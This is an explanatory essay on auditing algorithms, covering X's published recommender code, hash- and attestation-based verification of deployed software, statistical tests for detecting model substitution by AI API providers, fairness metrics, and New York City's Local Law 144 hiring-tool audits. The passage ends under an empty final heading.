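The September 2025 update built the timeline around a new pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the release. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the current release does not define, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranking model. An auditor who searched the code for "competitor" could easily have accused X of suppressing its rivals today, based on code that the new pipeline never calls. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have made such errors themselves without the reachability check.

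The check covers only the connections in the published code, and X may have connected things differently on its own servers. So the 36 references don't show whether any of the old code still runs there.

### A label for political leaning

When X switches on Grok's part of the system, it attaches 13 pieces of information to each post. One is a label for the post's political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as "used only for metrics tracking". The rest of the release is consistent with this, since no filter, score adjustment or model input uses the label.

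The system can count how many left, right and neutral posts it has served to a viewer and log the counts with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default. The release does not show whether X has turned it on, or whether anyone uses the counts for advertising, user profiling or training other models. To find out, an auditor would need the production setting and a list of the systems that read the logs.

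### When a language model makes the judgment

Suppose the benefits office replaces the rule about rent and income with "if the language model labels the claim suspicious, add 20 points". The code is as short as before and still shows the 20 points, but it no longer shows what makes a claim suspicious, because that judgment now happens inside the model.

X has made a change of this kind. In 2023 it published the training code for a model that detected abusive posts, including the model's type and its eight categories. It did not publish the trained weights, but a researcher with access to them could have studied which posts the model classified as abusive. In the 2025 release, labels such as "spam", "slop" and "low quality" come from Grok, and the release defines none of them. The names are weak evidence of the criteria. For example, Bekavac and Mayer report that a "safety blocklist" in Muse,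 Meta's AI agent, included the websites of the *New York Times* and the BBC.

Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help, but an auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different label. X's system labels each post once and stores the result, so every later decision about the post uses that label. To check past decisions, an auditor would need the stored labels as well as the model.

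In January 2026, X published a separate, rewritten recommender, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the new ranking model uses an architecture taken from Grok, and that X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the new code less transparent than earlier versions for this reason. Other researchers called the release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

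### What would close the gaps

Bekavac and Mayer ask for four additions to releases like the one they audited:

- For the language model, the prompt templates, the training objectives and the measured performance on each type of label. This would move Grok's labels from Class III to Class II.
- The values of all parameters in production, including those in experiments. This would move the weights and switches from Class II to Class I.
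- A list of the pipelines in use, with unused code marked or removed.
- A new version of the release whenever the production system changes. In March 2023 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but this repository has had two substantive updates since then.

For some questions, auditors also want test results. To measure how the checkmark affects a post's score, for instance, an auditor could have the ranking model score the same posts with and without the checkmark, much as Lighthouse Reports did with gender in Rotterdam's model. A release that included the trained model and realistic inputs would let outsiders run this test. Without them, a reader can tell that the checkmark is an input to the model but not whether it raises or lowers a post's score.

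### The case for and against publishing

Even partial releases have revealed things users could not otherwise confirm. The code Twitter released in March 2023 multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that Musk had already announced an advantage for subscribers. But evidence in the code might matter to the American consumer protection agency, which could require labels on paid promotion. Because X left the earlier versions online, Bekavac and Mayer could also show that the multipliers were gone by 2025, although a service that puts checkmarked authors first by default still supplied push notifications.

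Readers can easily misinterpret such findings. The Knight Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* cautions that multiplying a post's score by 4 does not multiply its audience by 4. If a post scores 0.1 and its rivals all score 1, quadrupling its score leaves it in last place, but if it scores 0.9, the same boost takes it to the top. According to NYU's *Elon Musk's plan to open source the twitter algorithm won't solve anything*, Twitter's engineers worried, among other things, that people might take pieces of code out of context and present them as signs of bias. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*, reported that some critics thought the 2023 release itself misleading because vital data was missing, and that one called it "completely dishonest". These are better reasons to publish more of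 the system and explain it better than to publish nothing, because without the code nobody could have corrected the misreadings or found the multipliers.

Gaming is a more serious objection to full publication. If claimants know that the benefits program adds 20 points when rent exceeds income, dishonest ones can report a lower rent. The risk depends on the rule. Claimants can't change their nationality, so publishing a rule about it would give cheats little help and would let everyone else object to it. An office could also publish its general rules and reserve the few that cheats could exploit for an auditor who has promised confidentiality.

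Kroll and colleagues would go further and let an operator keep the whole rule secret if it can prove that it followed the rule. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* objects that this leaves too much discretion with the developers and gives the public no say in what the rule should be. Proof that the office applied the postcode rule to everyone wouldn't help residents who think it shouldn't score postcodes at all. They need to know that the rule exists. A plain description might tell them this as well as the code would, but only if someone has checked the description against the code. Vendors often resist disclosure by claiming that their code is a trade secret, and the law on such claims varies.

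On 13 August 2026, X made its newer repository more informative by adding the ranking weights in use and the code that filters posts. Using these files, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X gives copying a post's link 40 times as much weight as a like. The 30 zeros in the 2025 code could not have shown this. X also announced a tool that helps users see whether it has restricted their posts, according to Social Media Today. Conclusions from this code hold only if the published files match the ones on X's servers, which Musk has promised to let outsiders check, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

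## Whether the audited program is the one in use

An audit result applies to the program the auditor examined, with its settings at the time. Suppose an auditor examines the benefits program in March and reports that nationality never changes a score. In May the vendor delivers an update that fixes a rounding error and adds a rule about foreign bank accounts. Nobody meant to mislead anyone, but the March report describes a program that is no longer in use. An operator who does want to mislead can show auditors one version and run another.

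X's published code raises the same problem, because outsiders can't check whether X runs it. Bekavac and Mayer tied all their findings to one archived version of the repository, so anyone can check the same lines.

### Comparing fingerprints

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 digits and letters. The hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3, so a single capital letter changes it completely. A check of the benefits program could work like this:

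1. The auditor computes the hash of the program she examined and prints it in her report.
2. Months later, an inspector copies the program from the server that scores claims.
3. The inspector computes the hash of that copy on her own laptop.
4. If the two hashes differ, the files differ. If they match, the files are almost certainly identical.

Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two for SHA-256. With MD5, an older method, a laptop can produce such a pair in seconds. If an audit identifies programs by their MD5 hashes, a dishonest vendor could prepare a harmless and a harmful program with the same hash, submit the harmless one and install the other.

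A matching hash also covers only the files the auditor hashed. If the cut-off of 80 and the list of risk areas are in separate files, she has to hash those too. The tax authority's records arrive from outside, so she has no file to hash for them.

The inspector still has to trust whatever produces the hash. If she has the server compute it, a dishonest operator can make the server return the hash printed in the report. If she copies the disk herself, she has to trust that the office showed her the right server and that this server runs the program stored on the disk.

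### Signed files and rebuilt programs

With code signing, each machine checks a file's signature before installing it. The developer computes the hash of a new version and signs it with a secret key. The machines hold the matching public key and reject any file whose signature is invalid. A valid signature shows who approved the file but not what the file does, so the auditor has to trust whoever holds the secret key. She also has to trust the process that produced the file. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds inserted a backdoor while the company was building an update. SolarWinds then signed the update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

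A regulator could hold the signing key instead, so that machines accept only versions it has approved. But old signatures remain valid, so the machines must also reject outdated versions to prevent the office from going back to last year's program.

Reproducible builds address the weakness that the SolarWinds attackers exploited. A compiler translates source code into the file that the computer runs. Two people who build the same source code often get slightly different files, for example because their tools insert the date. Developers can remove these differences so that everyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An auditor who has read the source can then build the program herself and compare its hash with that of the vendor's file.

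An auditor who rebuilds the program from source code no longer has to trust the vendor's build computers, but she does have to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler can add a backdoor to the programs it builds and to new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. If several people rebuild the program with tools from independent sources, an attacker would have to corrupt all of those tools to hide a backdoor this way.

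An auditor can rarely confirm which machine-learning model is in use by rebuilding it, because training on the same data can produce different models. She has to hash the weights she examined and compare the result with a hash of the weights in use.

### A chip that reports what the machine has loaded

Remote attestation lets an auditor check a machine without visiting it. It relies on a security chip or a protected part of the processor:

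1. As the machine starts, it records the hash of each piece of software in the chip before running it.
2. The auditor sends the machine a new random number.
3. The chip signs the recorded hashes and the random number with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the version she examined.

The random number prevents the operator from sending a recording of an earlier answer.

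In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much such protection slows a small language model running on an Nvidia chip. Text output per second fell by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15 percent with a single request. The researchers point out that the auditor also needs to know which hashes to expect, which requires open-source software on the server and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of models.

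Attestation requires the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator, and to trust that nobody has extracted the chip's key. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from Intel server chips using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because the operator has the machine in its own building.

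The operator might also send the work to another machine. A customer who connects directly to an attested server can check it before sending any data. But a benefit claimant never connects to the scoring program, so the office could show the auditor one server and score claims on another. To prevent this, the attested machine could sign every score it produces.

### Voting and gambling machines

Voting machines have a narrow purpose and a formal approval process, so it should be easier to check which program they run. Under the American federal certification programme, a laboratory tests the voting system and builds the software from the source code it has reviewed. Counties can then compare the hash of the software on their machines with the hash of the laboratory's build.

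Shortly before the 2012 presidential election, critics alleged that Ohio had arranged for the vendor ES&S to install uncertified software on vote-tabulating computers in 39 counties. State officials replied that the software only converted results into a format for reporting and did not count votes. A candidate for Congress sued, and on election day a federal judge refused to block the software.

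A matching hash for the certified counting program would not have settled this dispute, because another program on the same computer might be able to change the file where the counting program stores its totals. An inspector would need to examine everything installed on the computer. If voters use paper ballots, election officials can also count a random sample by hand, which tests the result regardless of which software the machines ran.

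Strict control of versions can also delay security fixes. A fix changes the hash just as a fraudulent change would, so a county may have to leave a known weakness open until the fix has been approved.

A gambling inspector can choose a slot machine on the casino floor without warning, open it, and compare the fingerprint of its program with that of the approved version. But in the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, rigged slot machines to pay out after a particular sequence of coins, reportedly by tampering with the equipment inspectors used to check the machines. Regulators therefore also have to protect their own testing tools.

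### Testing a model over the internet

Now suppose the benefits office pays another company for access to a language model that labels claims. The auditor has no access to the company's servers and sees only the model's replies. With an ordinary program, she could run a few thousand past claims through the audited copy and look for scores that differ. This doesn't work well for language models. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to online services and to their own copies of the same models, with random word choice switched off, and the replies never matched exactly. They attribute this to differences in hardware and software.

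Auditors therefore use statistical tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) investigated unofficial resellers of well-known AI models. It identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. One test, LLMmap, sends a set of prompts and looks for the known model whose replies are most similar. For 11 of the 24 offerings, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two of the resellers sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

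Zhang and colleagues measured how often such tests are wrong by setting up three honest services and three that secretly used another model. With 100 queries per service, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services in 3 percent of trials and missed substitutions in 5 percent. A second test, which checks whether two sets of replies follow the same statistical distribution, used 600 requests. It gave false alarms in 4.67 percent of trials and missed 18.67 percent of substitutions. The experiment included only three kinds of substitution, so these rates may not hold for others.

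A correctly identified model can still perform poorly. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but through them the model answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause from these scores.

A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. The auditor needs the weights of the promised model and proceeds as follows:

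1. She sends 200 prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. She uses her own copy of the promised model to calculate how improbable each reply is, compared with what that model would typically write. Suppose typical replies to a prompt average 40 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 5. A reply that measures 58 is then 3.6 standard deviations above the average.
3. She adjusts for the "temperature", a setting that makes word choice more or less random and that honest providers may set differently. She picks the temperature at which the 200 results centre on zero.
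4. She counts the replies that are still more than 3 standard deviations above the average. If there are too many, she flags the provider.

For short replies from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200. It came from applying the same procedure to honest replies under 18 different configurations. Across 26 ordinary services that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. The table shows the chance of catching a provider that replaces 10 percent of this model's replies:

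| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family (Qwen3.8-Flash) | 83% | 99% |
| Related model that is cheaper to run (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | 73% | 100% |
| Previous version, from an outside provider (Qwen3.6-27B) | 33% | 69% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform (Qwen3.6-27B) | 42% | 0% |

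With 400 requests, the chances of detecting the outside provider's version rose to 62 and 93 percent. But the test almost never detected the developer's own version in long replies, even when that version supplied a quarter of them.

A flag does not prove substitution either. One provider openly adds its own instructions to users' requests, and the test flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short replies and 99 percent with long ones. The auditor therefore has to ask about such instructions before accusing a provider of substitution.

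Compressed models are particularly hard to detect. Providers can save money by storing the weights with less precision, which changes the replies only slightly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of compressed and original models, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A distribution test did better on large models, but when only 20 percent of the replies came from the compressed version, it flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable, because a provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different one. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send them to the genuine model.

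### When the system changes during or after the audit

A system can change while researchers are studying it. In the autumn of 2020, a team working with Meta compared Facebook's usual news feed with one that showed the newest posts first, and published the results in *Science* in July 2023. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the article had not accounted for emergency changes to the usual feed around the presidential election. According to University College Dublin, Meta introduced 63 such changes from about the start of November. The changes reduced views of misinformation by at least 24 percent, and the feed returned to its earlier practice in March 2021. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite the study as a case where the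 algorithm changed without notice.

Such a change can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people normally see 100 misleading posts a month in the usual feed and 90 in the newest-first feed, and that the emergency measures cut the first number to 76. A study during the emergency would find fewer misleading posts in the usual feed, although in normal months it has more.

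Continuous monitoring can reveal that something has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 online model services for more than four months. They requested only the first piece of each reply and the probabilities of the most likely alternatives, then looked for sudden shifts in the average probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes. Two providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details. The method costs about $0.14 per service a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 percent of the services they could reach through the OpenRouter marketplace returned the necessary probabilities.

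*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes this requirement. The method looks for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely, so that even a small change in the model can change which word is more likely. Over 23 days, it detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One provider's public log confirmed that the provider had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

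Neither method shows whether the provider changed the model or only the equipment it runs on. An alarm also doesn't establish whether the property the auditor checked still holds, so she has to repeat her tests. A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, and a hash of the weights would not reveal such a change. Chauvin and colleagues mention, for example, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected up to 16 percent of requests to one Claude model and went undetected for weeks.

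For the benefits office, the auditor could arrange unannounced hash checks. If the office uses an unapproved version for 30 days of the year, four visits on random days have about a 29 percent chance of catching it (1 − (335/365)^4). Twelve visits raise the chance to 64 percent. An automatic daily check would catch any unapproved version that stays in use for a full day, as long as the operator cannot tamper with the check.

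After a legitimate update, the auditor can start with the lines that changed. This can still be a lot of work. Bekavac and Mayer report that X's September 2025 update added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. New lines can also change the effect of old ones. If the office retrains its model every night, no auditor can study each version by hand. She could instead require every new version to pass a fixed set of automatic tests before it scores claims, but the tests check only the properties that somebody thought to include.

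Some results become outdated even if the program stays the same. For example, the office investigates citizens at a rate of 8 percent and non-citizens at a rate of 18 percent, but these rates also depend on who files claims. If rents rise faster than incomes, the same program will flag more people, and the gap between the groups may change. The auditor therefore has to remeasure such rates from time to time.

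Repeated audits also can't undo decisions that an unapproved version has already made. To correct them, the office has to find the affected claims and score them again, which it can do only if it has kept the original data and a record of which version scored each claim.

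## Average treatment of groups, and New York City's bias audits

The benefits office pays 92 percent of citizens' claims without an investigation, but only 82 percent of non-citizens' claims. An auditor who has every decision from the year can calculate these rates exactly. More often she has only a sample, and her result depends on which measure she uses, how many cases she has and where they come from. New York City has required audits that compare groups in this way for some hiring software since 2023.

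### Subtracting or dividing

Godinot and colleagues write the demographic parity gap as a subtraction:

d = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0)

Here h(X) = 1 means that the system h gives case X the favourable decision, and A is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A system passes if the gap, in either direction, is no larger than a tolerance set in advance. For the benefits office, d is 0.10.

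The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest rate. For the benefits office it is 0.82 / 0.92, or 0.89. American regulators have traditionally applied a "four-fifths rule" to hiring, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The benefits office would pass this test. But if the auditor compares the rates of being investigated instead, the ratio is 8 / 18, or 0.44, and the office would fail, even though the gap between the groups is still 10 points.

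The ratio is more informative than the difference when few people are selected. If an employer advances 2 percent of the men who apply and 1 percent of the women, the difference is only one percentage point, but a woman's chance of advancing is half a man's.

Both measures use only the decisions, so the auditor doesn't need to know whether they were right. A test for equal error rates would compare, for example, the shares of qualified men and qualified women whom the tool rejects. These shares are hard to measure in hiring because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job. One measure also can't substitute for another, as Amsterdam's contradictory results showed.

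### Sampling error

Suppose an auditor submits 200 applications from men and 200 from women to a hiring tool, and the operator returns the tool's honest answers. The tool selects 60 men (30 percent) and 50 women (25 percent), a gap of 5 points. The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 points. The true gap could plausibly be 14 points in the men's favour or 4 points in the women's. The impact ratio is 0.83, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.61 to 1.15, so the auditor can't tell whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. If she reports "no significant difference", she has ruled out very little.

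To halve the margin, she needs four times as many cases. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 3,800 applications per group.

Smaller groups make this much harder. New York's audits cover two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. If the auditor's 400 applicants were spread evenly across the combinations, each would have fewer than 29 people, and the margin of error for comparing two of them would be about 23 points. Real applicant pools are uneven, so some combinations might contain two or three people.

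The impact ratio has a further problem with small groups, because it compares everyone with whichever group happens to do best. If a tool selects 30 percent of every group in the long run, a sample of 14 groups of 29 people would typically have a highest rate of around 45 percent and a lowest of around 15 percent. The lowest ratio would be about 0.35, although the tool treats all groups alike. An auditor who checks many small groups will therefore find alarming ratios by chance, but leaving those groups out means missing any real harm to them.

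### Whose applications

A larger sample helps only if it comes from the right source. Suppose a hiring tool gives points for unbroken employment and never reads the applicant's sex. Three auditors test it on different applications and get these (invented) results:

| Applications | Men selected | Women selected | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented profiles, each submitted once as a man's and once as a woman's | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 1.00 |
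| The employer's real applicants from last year | 34% | 24% | 10 points | 0.71 |
| A test set in which men and women have similar careers | 31% | 29% | 2 points | 0.94 |

All three results are correct. The results for the invented profiles show that changing the sex alone has no effect. Those for the real applicants show what the tool did to the people who applied, among whom more women had taken time off work. Those for the test set show what would happen if the applicants were different. An employer that wanted a reassuring number could truthfully publish the first or third result.

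Even when an audit uses data from real applicants, its result applies only to one employer and one period. The same tool could produce a 10-point gap between groups at a bank and none at a hospital.

### A dispute over auditing for discrimination

Scholars disagree about how useful it is to look for discrimination in a system's inputs and outputs. Kroll and colleagues argue that tools available during a system's design are far more powerful than any that outsiders can add afterwards. A developer can, for instance, prove that a credit model ignores race, or train a model to satisfy a chosen measure of fairness. A reply in the same law review describes Kroll and colleagues as sceptical of auditing because it has technical limits and because American law may prevent operators from acting on what an audit finds.

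The legal worry comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. Firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion sued and won. If correcting a racial disparity can itself be unlawful discrimination, an operator that discovers a gap after the fact may not be allowed to correct it. Kroll and colleagues take the case as a reason to design systems to prevent discrimination from the start.

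The reply defends auditing on both counts. It argues that technical tools cannot guarantee fair outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so somebody has to measure what the system does. Social scientists have long tested human decisions this way. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with typically white names drew about 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. On the law, the reply reads *Ricci* narrowly, arguing that New Haven took something away from identifiable people because of race, whereas an operator that revises its algorithm for future applicants does not.

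The benefits office example supports the reply's first argument, because only the outcomes would reveal the effect of a proxy such as language fluency. But the doubts about technical limits are justified when an operator wants to show that there is no discrimination, because a sample leaves a margin of error and a gap between groups does not show what caused it. Kroll and colleagues warn that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. An auditor can use their methods to establish that a program does not use nationality, and the reply's method to find out how its decisions affect non-citizens.

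### Which hiring tools New York covers

New York City tried this kind of measurement on a large scale with Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021 and which took effect in July 2023. The Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

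The law applies to software based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase. It counts a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's score or ranking alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
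- uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way, including human judgments

Whether the law applies therefore depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé scorer and combine its score with a written test and an interview, using weights that applicants can't see. One gives the score 40 percent and the test and interview 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one, because it gives the score and the test 33 percent each and the interview 34 percent.

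The rule has also caused confusion. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) said the law applies to employers that depend "solely" on AI, which is only the first of the three cases. Some employers posted statements that they did not rely solely on such tools, apparently believing this exempted them.

### What the yearly audit calculates

For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. Many tools give scores instead. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's share.

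Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers don't use the median score as the cutoff for choosing candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 50 applicants with the highest scores, and 40 of them are men. The interview rates are 8 percent for men and 2 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25 that the official audit would not show. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring differences along the whole range of scores.

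Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.25 and still comply fully with the law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. When the law took effect, news outlets wrongly reported that companies would have to prove that their hiring software was not sexist or racist.

Auditors must report on sex, race and ethnicity, but need not report on age, disability or pregnancy. They may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The city added this exception because small samples give unreliable rates, but the groups it most often removes are Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. The exception is also a poor guide to reliability. Auditors may leave out a group of 1,900 people in a pool of 100,000, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate, but must include a group of 10 in a pool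 of 500.

### Who chooses the data

The employer and its auditor choose the data within loose limits. The standard source is historical data, meaning records of real candidates the tool has assessed. The auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data, and the city's rules don't specify what test data must look like. Cen and Alur add that an audit may exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, as long as the employer discloses this. They also note that the rules leave the auditor's access to the algorithm, and much of the interpretation, to the auditor or whoever writes professional standards.

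Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. In at least one case, the test "scores" came from a random number generator. Random scores will show little difference between men and women, even if the real tool treats them differently.

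Pooling causes a less obvious problem, which is that a reader often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. It may be very little. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, that seemed to share results from the same analyses. The rules on pooling may explain this, but an applicant to JetBlue who reads such a report may be seeing results mainly for other companies' applicants.

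### Results of the published audits

Of the 116 audits, 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race and ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex. Small groups can easily produce low ratios by chance, so the 53 percent figure doesn't show that half the tools discriminate.

Some audits contained plain mistakes. The group with the highest rate has a ratio of 1 by definition, yet 54 percent of audits gave at least one group a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the baseline. In other cases, the reported selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

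Missing information about applicants creates more uncertainty than these errors. Applicants don't have to state their sex or race, and 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some of them. A few audits lacked it for most. The required ratios exclude these people. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 advanced, 100 women, of whom 45 advanced, and 50 people whose sex is unknown. The reported ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. If those 50 people were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 / 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would be 0.60. If they all advanced, the ratio would be 1.27.

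Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants were of unknown group, and 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent. An auditor could easily narrow the range by reporting how many applicants of unknown group advanced, which the law does not require.

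Some companies nevertheless described their results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, cites the New York audits as an example of how an audit can meet every formal requirement and still be incomplete.

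### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the first large study of employers' compliance, covers the law's first months. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, taking up to 30 minutes on each. They found that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

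The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no public audit might not use such tools, might have decided that its use falls outside the city's definition, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

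Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but refrained from using them for jobs in New York. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

An employer with a poor result also has a reason not to publish it. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiffs in a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios in two categories. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped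 using the tool.

This probably made the tools look better in the early published results than they were. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. The later figure of 53 percent differs from this less than it seems to, because it counts whole audits, and an audit with 30 ratios is included if just one is low.

Few companies still published their audits. A crowd-sourced list had reached 25 companies by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one, so the two could be compared only if somebody had saved a copy of the old one.

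### The state reviews the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants who receive no notice also usually don't know that a tool has scored them, so they have little reason to complain. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

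The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison does not cover companies that had published none.

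The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt describe its reply most fully in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced the HireVue reports with matching results. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

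The second refusal matters most because null compliance prevents outsiders from finding violators. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, concluding that the department may look for violations without a complaint but rarely does.

Both groups of researchers would change the law. Wright and colleagues would apply it to every tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep all audits, old and new, on a public website. Under these rules, a missing audit would be strong evidence of a violation, provided the city could find out who uses the tools.

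### The position in 2026

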